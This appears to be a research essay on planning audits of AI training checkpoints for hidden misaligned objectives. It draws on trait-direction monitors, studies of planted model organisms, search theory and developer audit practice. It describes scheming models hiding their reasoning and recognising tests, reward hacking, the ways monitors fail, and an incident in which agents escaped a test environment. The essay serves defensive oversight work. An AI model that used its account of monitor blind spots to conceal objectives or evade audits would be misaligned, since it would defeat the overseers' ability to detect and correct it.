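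In the trait-space study, Huy Nghiem and colleagues followed four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters through fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they found a direction in each model's activations for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find each direction, they instructed the model to show the trait or its opposite, then took the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

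Every ten training steps, the researchers ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each of seven directions. A monitor for each model used these seven numbers to predict the share of misaligned answers. They calibrated the monitors on four fine-tuning datasets and tested them on three others.

To find the true share of misaligned answers, they asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its gradable answers were misaligned. The table compares the monitors with simpler ones on the 468 test checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

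| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Main direction of that movement only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Movement along one "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The "evil" direction is a persona vector (Chen et al., 2025). It is the difference between a model's average activations when it gives evil answers and when it gives helpful ones.

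The seven-trait monitors can distinguish dangerous changes in a model from safe ones. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the same prompts about extreme sports, once with reckless answers and once with safe ones. Training Llama on the safe answers moved its activations 72% as far as training it on the reckless ones, but produced no misaligned answers. Across all four models, the monitors missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

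However, the monitors gave little advance warning. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, they raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The median lead was zero steps. An auditor can use the monitors to avoid testing behaviour at every checkpoint, but not to predict when dangerous behaviour will begin.

The date of onset is also uncertain. When 72 answers are gradable, a checkpoint counts as dangerous if at least five are misaligned. If a model's true rate of misaligned answers is 6%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points from chance alone. A model whose behaviour changes slowly could therefore appear to cross the threshold one or two checkpoints early or late.

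### When the monitors fail

The monitors worked less well when the training differed from the runs used to calibrate them.

| Test | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same models and type of fine-tuning | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Same models, with training updating all the weights | 21.7% | 0% |
| Phi-4 14B, calibrated on the four smaller models | 0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, calibrated on the four smaller models | 100% | 0% |
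| Qwen 2.5 14B, calibrated on its own runs | 16.4% | 0% |
| Models already misaligned at the start | 100% | 0% |

The original monitors were built for LoRA fine-tuning, which moved the activations gradually over about 60 steps, whereas the drift in full fine-tuning levelled off by step 10. The monitors still ranked the fully fine-tuned checkpoints well, but their predictions were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold would have cut the share of missed cases to 8.9%, but the researchers found that threshold using the correct answers, which an auditor wouldn't have.

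The last row shows the risk of assuming that the objective is absent at the start. The monitors measure change since the first checkpoint, so they can miss misalignment that was already there. Recalibrating them helped only partly. For example, with the threshold for "dangerous" raised to 22% misaligned answers, the recalibrated monitors missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones. An auditor should therefore give the absent state a starting probability below one unless separate evidence shows that the first checkpoint is clean.

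A monitor also needs examples of what it should detect. In one test, the researchers removed most of the harmful datasets from calibration, leaving three dangerous checkpoints for Llama and none for Qwen or Gemma. The monitors for these three models missed every dangerous checkpoint in runs on harmful advice. Mistral's monitor still had 65 dangerous examples, from other kinds of data, and missed only 1.9% of them in those runs. An auditor without examples of the hidden objective would have to hope that other kinds of misalignment look similar.

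### What sets the onset probability

The same runs could give a first estimate of the onset probability. Of the 36 test runs, 24 became dangerous, which is the share expected from a constant onset probability of 8.7% per interval over the 12 intervals in each run. But all 24 runs on financial advice and misinformation became dangerous, and none of the 12 runs on number sequences did. The average is therefore wrong for both groups, and an auditor would need to know what data the model was training on.

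The training method also affects how often models give misaligned answers. Llama never crossed the threshold on number sequences under LoRA, but averaged 9.3% misaligned answers when training updated all its weights. In a separate comparison across three datasets, the average share of misaligned answers rose from 7% to 23% to 29% as the researchers added more weights. They chose datasets from research on emergent misalignment, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary training.

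Once training had started, the direction of change was more predictable than its speed. At the end of the calibration runs, a single direction accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the seven traits. It consisted mainly of lower harmlessness, lower helpfulness and more power-seeking. Part of this figure reflects overlap between the trait directions, since random drift could account for as much as 54.5%. Harmful runs also moved in much the same direction whether training updated all the weights or only the added ones. But in Llama and Gemma, training on harmless mathematics problems moved the model in almost the same direction, though less far. An auditor therefore can't tell from the direction alone whether an objective is appearing.

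Some onsets may have a precursor. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) connect emergent misalignment with reward hacking, where a model learns to get a high score without doing the task properly. If misalignment tends to follow reward hacking, an auditor could split the absent state into two states, before and after the model learns to reward hack. Suppose the onset probability per interval is 1% in the first state and 20% in the second. Over five intervals, the chance of onset is about 5% for a model that hasn't learned to reward hack and 67% for one that has. Testing for reward hacking would help the auditor decide which training runs to search, but not where in the model to look.

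### Fitting a law to repeated runs

Oceanographers can release many buoys to learn how objects drift. The equivalent for training is to repeat the same run many times. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (2023), Hu, Chen and colleagues trained small networks 40 times on each of four tasks, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data.

At each checkpoint, they calculated 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to the sequences of statistics. In this model, a network moves between a few unobserved states as a Markov chain, and the statistics in state k follow a normal distribution with mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k.

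A fitting procedure searches for the transition probabilities, means and covariances that make the observed sequences most likely. Hu and colleagues chose the number of states using a score that penalises complexity, which gave three to six states depending on the task and training setup.

These states are stages in the training of a whole network and don't give the location of anything inside it. An auditor could use them to set the onset probability, but would need another source for the probabilities of moving between cells.

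In one task, a network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It first memorised its training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly. This delayed and often sudden improvement is called grokking. All the training runs started in the same state. Some went straight to the state where the network solved the task, while others passed through one or two more states first. On the direct route, which was the fastest, the overall size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations in the first transition, compared with 0.59 or 2.08 on the slower routes.

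The share of time that a run spent in each state explained 98% of the variation in how long it took to learn the task. Hu and colleagues point out that this analysis uses the states from the whole run, so it isn't a forecast. Part of the fit is also nearly guaranteed, since a run that takes longer to learn spends more of its time in the states that come before success. On two standard image tasks, all the runs followed the same path, and the time spent in each state explained less than 10% of the variation.

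An early transition might still help with forecasting. In an image network with two stabilising components removed, training runs took different paths out of the starting state. Runs on the faster path needed about 3,530 steps on average to reach 40% accuracy, and runs on the slower path needed about 7,260. The slower group had a standard deviation of 3,010 steps, so even an auditor who knew the path could predict the timing only roughly.

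A Markov chain can represent a sudden change as a jump from one state to another, but it doesn't make the timing of the jump predictable. If a network leaves a state with probability 0.05 in each interval, the average wait is 20 intervals and the standard deviation is 19.5. An auditor can still plan a search, because planning requires only probabilities. But if transitions usually happen after a particular amount of training, a plan that assumes a constant probability would put too much search effort at the wrong times. The auditor could fix this by letting that probability depend on the training step.

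Checkpoint spacing also matters when changes are sudden. In the trait-space runs with full fine-tuning, most of the drift had happened by step 10, so an auditor with checkpoints only from steps 0 and 10 would not see how the model changed between them.

### When the training data changes

A law fitted to one training setup may not hold for another. When Hu and colleagues restored a stabilising component to the addition network and trained it on smaller batches of examples, it learned about 30 times faster. All 40 runs then followed the same path, and none took the slower ones.

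The data can have just as much influence. Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, fitted a hidden Markov model to the weights of small classifiers instead of to a few summary statistics. The classifiers sorted Reddit posts by type of misinformation or predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews. Guan divided the Reddit data into 35 consecutive periods and the Yelp data into 56, then trained ten networks on each period.

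Two networks can do the same calculation with their internal units in different orders, so Guan first matched the units across networks. Guan then used a standard compression method to reduce each network's weights to three numbers. The hidden Markov model divided the Reddit timeline into 11 states and the Yelp timeline into 15.

A network trained on one period did better on other periods in the same state than on periods in different states. For Reddit, the difference was 0.109 in F1, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1. Cutting the timeline into 11 blocks of about equal length instead gave a difference of 0.104. For Yelp, the figures were 0.018 and 0.017. Most of the advantage therefore came from grouping nearby periods together rather than from the fitted boundaries.

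The states also followed the data closely. For Reddit, networks transferred less well between states whose mixes of post types differed more (correlation −0.88). Transfer was less strongly correlated with the distance between the networks' weights (−0.62), even though Guan had used only the weights to find the states.

This suggests an auditor should build the data schedule into the motion law. If a developer switches from general text to mathematics at a known step, the onset and movement probabilities can change at that step too. But the evidence is indirect, because Guan trained a new network for each period. A model that continues training keeps some of what it learned earlier, so its internals may change more gradually. Guan's method also doesn't let the sequence return to a state it has left, whereas a developer might use the same kind of data twice.

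### Too few runs of the largest models

Repeating a training run 40 times takes little compute for a small network but a lot for one of the largest models, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. They studied one larger language model, BERT, using five runs that other researchers had published. Two runs took one path and three took another, although their training loss did not differ. Five runs are enough to show that there is more than one path, but not to estimate how often a model takes each one.

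The same problem applies to onset. Suppose auditors could examine finished models perfectly and found no hidden objective in any of them. At 95% confidence, 40 clean runs would put the chance of onset in a run below about 7%. Five clean runs would only put it below 45%, and a single run below 95%. Checkpoints within one run don't solve this, because they share a random seed and data.

A developer might instead estimate the law from smaller models. The trait-space results give this some support, since the datasets that caused the most misalignment in the four smaller models also tended to cause the most in the two 14-billion-parameter models, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.93. This held even for Qwen 14B, where monitors calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. Small models may therefore be more useful for predicting which training data is risky than for detecting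 the resulting misalignment in a larger model.

These models are still small by current standards. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, so they leave open whether the same pattern holds in reinforcement learning.

### Do planted objectives behave like natural ones?

Auditors could also plant a known objective in a model, continue training, and record how the objective moves. This can't show when a natural objective would appear, because the auditors decide when to plant theirs. A planted objective might also move differently from a natural one.

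Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, show that the method used to plant a hidden rule in a model affects what auditors find. They took 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a rule of this kind, for example about when to recommend buying a car. That training had also lowered the models' chat quality to 86% of the original model's, and a judge could often tell their reasoning from the original's. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, which did less damage.

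The damage was related to how well some tools worked. One of them, the logit lens, translates a layer's activations into the words they make most likely. Across a separate set of 19 models with planted quirks, it revealed the quirk better in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

The relationship can also go the other way. Wang and colleagues planted medical biases based on a patient's race, sex or age, and used a similar tool to look for them. The tool revealed more of the racial bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less of the gender bias in models with better chat quality. These are only correlations, but they mean an auditor can't assume planted objectives are always easier or always harder to find than natural ones.

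Another of their experiments bears on movement. They blended the weights of a biased model with those of the original:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × biased weights

At q = 1, one model with the age bias chose the biased answer on 72% of the relevant questions. The bias was no weaker at q = 0.8, a fifth of the way back to the original weights, but at q = 0.6 and below it fell under the level the researchers required. The distance a model's weights have moved is therefore a poor measure of a behaviour's strength. A motion law based on distance could show steady change while the behaviour stayed the same and then dropped. Real training may not follow this straight line between two sets of weights, so the behaviour could also change in other ways.

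Wang and colleagues didn't test how planted behaviours move during further training. An auditor could test this by planting the same behaviour with several methods, training all the copies on the same data, and comparing how the behaviour moves in each. If the copies differ, the motion law depends on how the behaviour was planted, and the auditor shouldn't rely on any one version to predict a natural objective. Agreement would give the auditor more reason to use the planted behaviours for prediction, though a natural objective could still move differently from all of them.

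## A search plan over checkpoints, built and tested

No published work seems to use search theory to divide an audit among training checkpoints. One of the closest methods is TRACE, from *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026). It scores a checkpoint by comparing the change in its weights since a trusted checkpoint with the changes that harmful and harmless fine-tuning produce. This helps an auditor judge one checkpoint, but not decide how to divide a limited budget among several. The plan below is therefore new, and the probabilities in its example are invented.

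### Setting up the plan

As in the first section, the cells are regions of the model (such as groups of neighbouring layers), the periods are checkpoints, and the effort is auditing compute. The plan also includes the absent cell from the previous section. One unit of effort might be running a fixed number of new test prompts through newly trained probes, to keep the looks as independent as possible.

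The auditor then needs a starting probability for every cell, a motion law, and the sensitivity in each region at each checkpoint. If each checkpoint has its own fixed budget, this is Brown's problem, and the forward-backward algorithm gives the best plan.

The computation is easy compared with estimating the inputs. With 20 regions and the absent cell, a Markov chain has 420 separate probabilities for each interval between checkpoints. Nobody has enough training runs of a large model to estimate them all. An auditor would have to simplify, for instance by using one probability for onset, one for moving to a neighbouring region and one for disappearing.

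### Two checkpoints

Suppose the auditor has an early checkpoint and the final model, and divides the model into regions A and B. The sensitivity is 1 in A and 0.5 in B, and the auditor has two units of effort. The objective can follow four paths, and there is a 40% chance that it never appears. The table gives the probability of finding it on each path under three plans.

| Path | Probability | Final model only | One unit per checkpoint | Best split |
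|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in A | 0.2 | 0.487 | 0.632 | 0.736 |
| Moves from A to B | 0.2 | 0.487 | 0.777 | 0.811 |
| Stays in B | 0.1 | 0.487 | 0.393 | 0.283 |
| Appears late, in B | 0.1 | 0.487 | 0.393 | 0.283 |
| Never appears | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 1 | 0.292 | 0.360 | 0.366 |

If the auditor audits only the final model, the best plan puts 0.67 units into A and 1.33 into B. If each checkpoint gets one unit, the best plan puts the early checkpoint's unit into A and the final model's unit into B. If the auditor can divide the two units freely, the best plan puts 1.33 into A at the early checkpoint and 0.67 into B in the final model.

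The model has a hidden objective with probability 60% before the audit, so none of these plans can find one more than 60% of the time. A failed search is only modestly reassuring, because finding nothing in an audit with one unit per checkpoint lowers that probability to 37%.

The early checkpoint helps because the objective is easier to find in A, and half of the objectives that start in A move to B later. Searching A early is always better than searching it late, because every objective in A at the end was already there at the early checkpoint, and an early search can also find the objectives that are about to leave. By the same reasoning, searching B late is always better than searching it early.

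Planning ahead adds nothing when each checkpoint has one unit, because a myopic auditor would also search A first and then B. The gain over the final-only audit comes from searching the early checkpoint.

### One budget for the whole run

A fixed budget per checkpoint makes sense if auditors work alongside training and can't save unused compute. If the developer stores the checkpoints, auditors can divide one total budget among them.

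Stone, Brown and colleagues considered this problem for a planner who has one aircraft flight and can choose when to use it. If the whole flight must fit in one period, the planner works out the best stationary search for each period and picks the one with the highest probability of detection. In the example, the best choice is to spend both units on A at the early checkpoint, which finds the objective with probability 0.346, a higher probability than spending them on the final model.

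If the auditor can divide the effort among checkpoints, the problem is still convex, because the formula for the probability of failure is the same and a blend of two plans that each use two units also uses two units. The marginal gain now has to be equal across checkpoints as well as regions. With one unit per checkpoint, a small amount of extra effort raises the probability of detection by 0.118 per unit in A at the early checkpoint and 0.083 per unit in B in the final model, so the auditor should move effort to the early checkpoint. At the best split, both rates are 0.091.

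To find such a plan, the computer starts with a trial value for the common marginal gain and works through the periods repeatedly until the plan stops changing. It then adjusts the trial value and repeats the process until the total effort matches the budget. Stone, Brown and colleagues proposed this method in 1978 but had not programmed it.

In this example, the auditor doesn't need to know the budget in advance. The best plan uses the first 1.10 units of effort to search A at the early checkpoint, then divides any further effort between that search and B in the final model. An auditor who follows this order can stop at any time and will have made the best use of the effort so far. A crew at sea can't do this, because it can't go back to the first period after searching the second. With more regions and checkpoints, where a single look can cover many different paths, such an order may not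 exist.

### When the motion law is wrong

The next table keeps the chance that there is an objective by the end at 60% but varies how the chance reaches that level. It also adds the plan that searches only the early checkpoint and a worst-case plan that gives the best guarantee against the first two possibilities.

| Plan | Paths as assumed | All objectives appear late in B | All objectives appear late in A |
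|---|---|---|---|
| Final model only | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.292 |
| One unit per checkpoint | 0.360 | 0.236 | 0 |
| Best split | 0.366 | 0.170 | 0 |
| Early checkpoint only | 0.346 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case: 0.46 on A early, 1.54 on B late | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0 |

The final-only audit finds an objective with probability 0.487 whichever region it is in, so its chance of success is the same in every column. This probability doesn't depend on how the objective got there, so the auditor doesn't need a motion law.

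If the only alternative to the assumed law is that all objectives appear late in B, an auditor who is more than 45% sure of the law should prefer one unit per checkpoint to the final-only audit. Compared with one unit per checkpoint, the best split gains only 0.006 if the law is right and loses 0.066 if it is wrong, so the auditor would need to be 92% sure of the law to prefer the best split.

The worst-case plan beats the final-only audit in the first two columns. But it never searches A in the final model, so it can't find an objective that appears there late. An auditor should leave a region out of the final search only with good evidence that no objective could have appeared there since it was last searched.

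### The case for looking early

The final-only audit also relies on the objective being no harder to find at the end of training. *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gives reasons to doubt this. The post is about scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

The post argues that a model learning to scheme would probably have to write out its reasoning at first, where auditors could read it. With practice, the model might no longer need to, and training that rewards shorter answers would encourage it to stop. The model could also learn when it is likely to be caught. A developer who noticed alarming reasoning might train the model on more innocent-looking examples, which could remove the evidence without removing the goal.

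The post's author thinks there is more than about a 50% chance that scheming would be detectable during training but much harder to detect at the end. This is a judgement, and the author acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in ordinary training. The closest evidence in the post is that, on one set of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 mentioned less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, possibly because it recognised the tests too easily to need to reason about them.

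In search terms, the argument is that sensitivity falls over time. If sensitivity halves in the final model without the auditor knowing, the final-only audit's chance of success falls from 0.292 to 0.170. With one unit per checkpoint, the chance falls only from 0.360 to 0.313, because the search of earlier checkpoints is unaffected. The situation resembles that of the submarine heading for water where sonar hardly worked.

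### Going back to stored checkpoints

As long as the checkpoints exist, the auditor can search them in any order. The order doesn't affect the probability of missing an objective, which depends on the total of sensitivity times effort along the objective's path. The auditor can therefore wait until training has finished, measure how much the model changed between checkpoints, and then decide where to look. Waiting is a bad idea if the model could do harm during training, or if its developer is already using it internally.

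The auditor can also search the same checkpoint again with a better tool. If researchers invent a more sensitive probe next year, the old checkpoints will still be there to test it on.

Because an audit continues after a find, the auditor can use the find to decide where to look next. Suppose the auditor uses one unit on A at the early checkpoint and finds the objective. In the final model, the objective is equally likely to still be in A or to have moved to B. Putting the second unit on B, as originally planned, would find it with probability 0.197. Putting 0.80 on A and 0.20 on B raises this to 0.323.

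The true advantage is probably larger, because a confirmed find gives the auditor examples of the objective at work. The auditor can use these examples to train a better probe and measure its sensitivity at other checkpoints.

An auditor who finds a hidden objective in the final model can also search for when it began. Suppose the developer has stored 65 checkpoints, and the objective is absent from the first and present in the last. The auditor tests the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Six tests are enough to find the two consecutive checkpoints between which the objective appeared, provided that it stayed once it appeared and the tests are reliable. If a test misses the objective even once, the auditor will settle on the wrong interval.

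In its post, Apollo proposes a similar use for pairs of checkpoints. If two checkpoints are close together in training but behave very differently, the developer could give outside auditors only the training data used between them. This would expose less of the developer's commercially sensitive material and still give the auditors a good chance of finding the cause of the difference.

### Objectives that disappear before release

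Later training may remove an objective that the early checkpoint had. Apollo's post gives the example of a checkpoint that often uses slurs. If the released model doesn't use them, the earlier behaviour doesn't matter for safety, because slurs are easy to test for.

If the auditor cares only about objectives that survive into the released model, the best plan can change. Suppose training removes every objective that would otherwise have stayed in A. The final model then has an objective with probability 40%, always in B. Spending both units there finds it with probability 25.3%, and no plan does better. Spending one unit per checkpoint finds a surviving objective with probability 23.4%. If an objective that has since disappeared also counts, perhaps because it reveals a fault in the training process, one unit per checkpoint succeeds with probability 36.0%.

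The auditor may also be unable to tell whether an objective is gone or just harder to detect. Suppose the auditor finds an objective at an early checkpoint and thinks there is a 50% chance that later training removed it. If it is still there, a search of the final model would find it 40% of the time. If that search finds nothing, there is still a 38% chance that the released model has the objective, so the early find remains a reason for concern.

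### Misses with a common cause

So far, the example has assumed that each look is independent. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that the auditor's method can't detect this kind of objective anywhere in the model, however many times the auditor uses it. Every probability of detection is then multiplied by 0.7:

| Plan | Independent looks | 30% chance that the method is blind |
|---|---|---|
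| Final model only | 0.292 | 0.204 |
| One unit per checkpoint | 0.360 | 0.252 |
| Best split | 0.366 | 0.256 |

The order of the plans stays the same, because the blind spot affects them all equally. But it means that even with an unlimited budget, the auditor would find the objective at most 42% of the time. After a failed audit with one unit per checkpoint, the probability that there is an objective is 47% instead of 37%.

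Adding a second method helps more than adjusting the split. Suppose the second method is equally sensitive and has its own independent 30% chance of being blind. If the auditor divides each unit evenly between the two methods, the probability of detection rises from 0.252 to 0.273. This is about five times the gain from moving to the best split.

Audits of planted behaviours suggest that blind spots are common. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the best tool in AuditBench succeeded in 58% of audits on average, but in 87% and 83% for the two groups of models trained on documents. Its success rate on models trained on conversations must therefore have been only about 31%. An auditor who assumed that each audit had an independent 58% chance of success would expect at least one of three audits to find the behaviour 93% of the time. For a model trained on conversations, the figure would be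 about 67% if the audits were independent, and lower if they tended to fail for the same reason.

Different methods can also miss the same problems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that many evaluations have similar weaknesses, so combining them adds little assurance. For example, models may recognise a test. A second method that uses the same kind of test prompt would then be less useful than the calculation suggests. Combining methods that can fail for different reasons, such as test prompts and a search of the training data, would be more useful.

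### What an audit costs

The amount of computing an audit takes depends heavily on the method. In AuditBench, each audit ended once the auditing model had written 25,000 tokens, not counting the output of its tools. Sixteen audits of one model with one tool therefore used about 400,000 tokens, and doing the same for 50 checkpoints would take 20 million. These totals exclude the computing needed to run the target and the tools.

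Searching a model's internals can take far more resources. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), auditors who look for hidden objectives inside a finished model may train very large sparse autoencoders from scratch on billions of tokens, and this work is hard to automate for the largest models.

A method like this requires set-up at every checkpoint, which breaks one of Brown's assumptions. Suppose set-up takes half a unit per checkpoint. Searching both checkpoints would leave one unit for the search itself and give at most a 25.3% chance of finding the objective. Searching only the early checkpoint would leave 1.5 units and give 31.1%, while searching only the final model would give 23.6%. In this example, searching a second checkpoint stops being worthwhile once set-up takes more than about 0.15 units per checkpoint. Reusing an old dictionary or probe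 after realignment could reduce the set-up needed, as long as the auditor checks that it still works.

Continuous monitoring is another option. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its monitoring system uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors. Small classifiers check the model's activations at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more compute. Unlike a fixed search plan, this applies a little effort everywhere and more where a classifier flags something. But it can only examine what the model is already doing, whereas an auditor can choose prompts that might bring out a rare objective.

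Staff time and access can be scarcer than compute. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They investigated seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved.

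In their own experiments, they measured how access, data and compute affect an audit. They trained small networks to do three auditing tasks, varying how many layers the networks could read, how many queries they could make and how many parameters they had. Access to the first hidden layer beyond the outputs was crucial for detecting lies in four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, while more data and compute helped modestly. For kinds of lies missing from the training examples, more compute helped, but more access didn't always help.

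An auditor could use a similar experiment to measure a detection function instead of assuming it is exponential. Goyal and colleagues' results can't directly provide this function, because they use "compute" to mean the size of the auditing network, not the amount of searching, and their experiments require labelled examples of what the auditor is looking for.

### What developers examine during training

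In 2026, developers began to describe more of what they check before a model is finished. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company checked the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Before reinforcement learning, it looked for tasks that might reward cheating or power-seeking. During training, it monitored the model's attempts at the tasks for bad behaviour. The first check found many faulty tasks but missed some, which the model then trained on.

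These checks search the training data and the model's behaviour during training, not the internals of each checkpoint. Anthropic notes that they can miss several kinds of misalignment. For example, a model might learn a bad habit in pretraining that later training fails to remove, or generalise badly from data in which each example looks harmless. A model deliberately hiding its reasoning could also produce harmless-looking data.

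In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI also tests during training whether monitors can still detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions, which is close to remeasuring sensitivity at each checkpoint.

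Outside auditors have also started to get access to intermediate checkpoints. Apollo Research compared GPT-5.6 with pre-release checkpoints in July 2026, according to its *Scheming research*. By September, it had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

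In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other organisations. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can sample checkpoints and training records from it. METR decides what to prioritise within that run, so it will face a version of this section's allocation problem. Apollo will receive selected checkpoints and training data. Its team is six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

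Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, and OpenAI may withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). In a search plan, the search has zero sensitivity to anything the auditor can't examine. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a run produced a hidden objective, and that the objective, if it exists, is equally likely to be detectable only in the checkpoints the auditor can see or only in the others. If a perfect search of the accessible checkpoints found nothing, there would still be a 33% chance that the objective exists.

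Developers can also weaken the evidence by testing too often. *nostalgebraist's shortform* criticises a system card (a developer's published report on a model) that describes running the same evaluations on many checkpoints and using the results to adjust training. If the developer continues until a checkpoint passes, a pass is much weaker evidence that the model is aligned. For example, suppose a test independently catches a certain objective half the time at each checkpoint. If the objective never goes away, there is a 94% chance that at least one of four checkpoints will pass. An auditor using the plan in this section would treat a detection at any of the four as a reason to investigate all of them. It would also help to reserve some tests for the checkpoint that the developer intends to release.

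### Is the calculation worth doing?

The simplest alternative is to audit only the final model. The auditor then examines the model that people will use, needs no motion law, and needs only one set of tools. This is a sensible choice if the auditor knows little about how objectives develop, setting up tools for each checkpoint takes a lot of work, and there is no reason to think that the final model hides its objective better than earlier ones.

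Another rule is to search again after large changes, such as a switch from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. This avoids repeating a resource-intensive search on a model that has barely changed, but it is hard to decide what counts as large. The earlier experiments with fine-tuning and blended weights showed that the size of a change in activations or weights can be a poor guide to a change in behaviour. TRACE is more specific and needs no queries to the model. But it relies on reference checkpoints as examples of harmful training, so it may miss an objective unlike any of them.

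The full calculation is most useful when sensitivity differs greatly between checkpoints and the auditor has measured it, or when a developer has trained many similar models and can estimate the motion law from them. Otherwise, the example suggests that exact optimisation matters less than the broad choices. Searching the early checkpoint at all raised the probability of detection by 0.068, and finding the exact best split added only 0.006. A wrong motion law lowered the probability of detection by 0.124 for the plan with one unit per checkpoint.

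Writing down the inputs is worthwhile even without the full calculation, because an auditor who has assigned a probability to the absent cell and a sensitivity to every region can work out how much reassurance a clean result should give.

Researchers could test the plan by planting objectives in many models at different points in training, saving the checkpoints, and having auditors follow different plans with the same budget. They would need to estimate the motion law from one set of runs and test the plans on another. If the true success rates were 36.0% and 29.2%, as in the example, reliably telling the two plans apart would take about 730 independently trained models per plan. Testing both plans on the same models could reduce that number. Repeated audits of a few models wouldn't be a good substitute, because the audits can all miss for the same reason.
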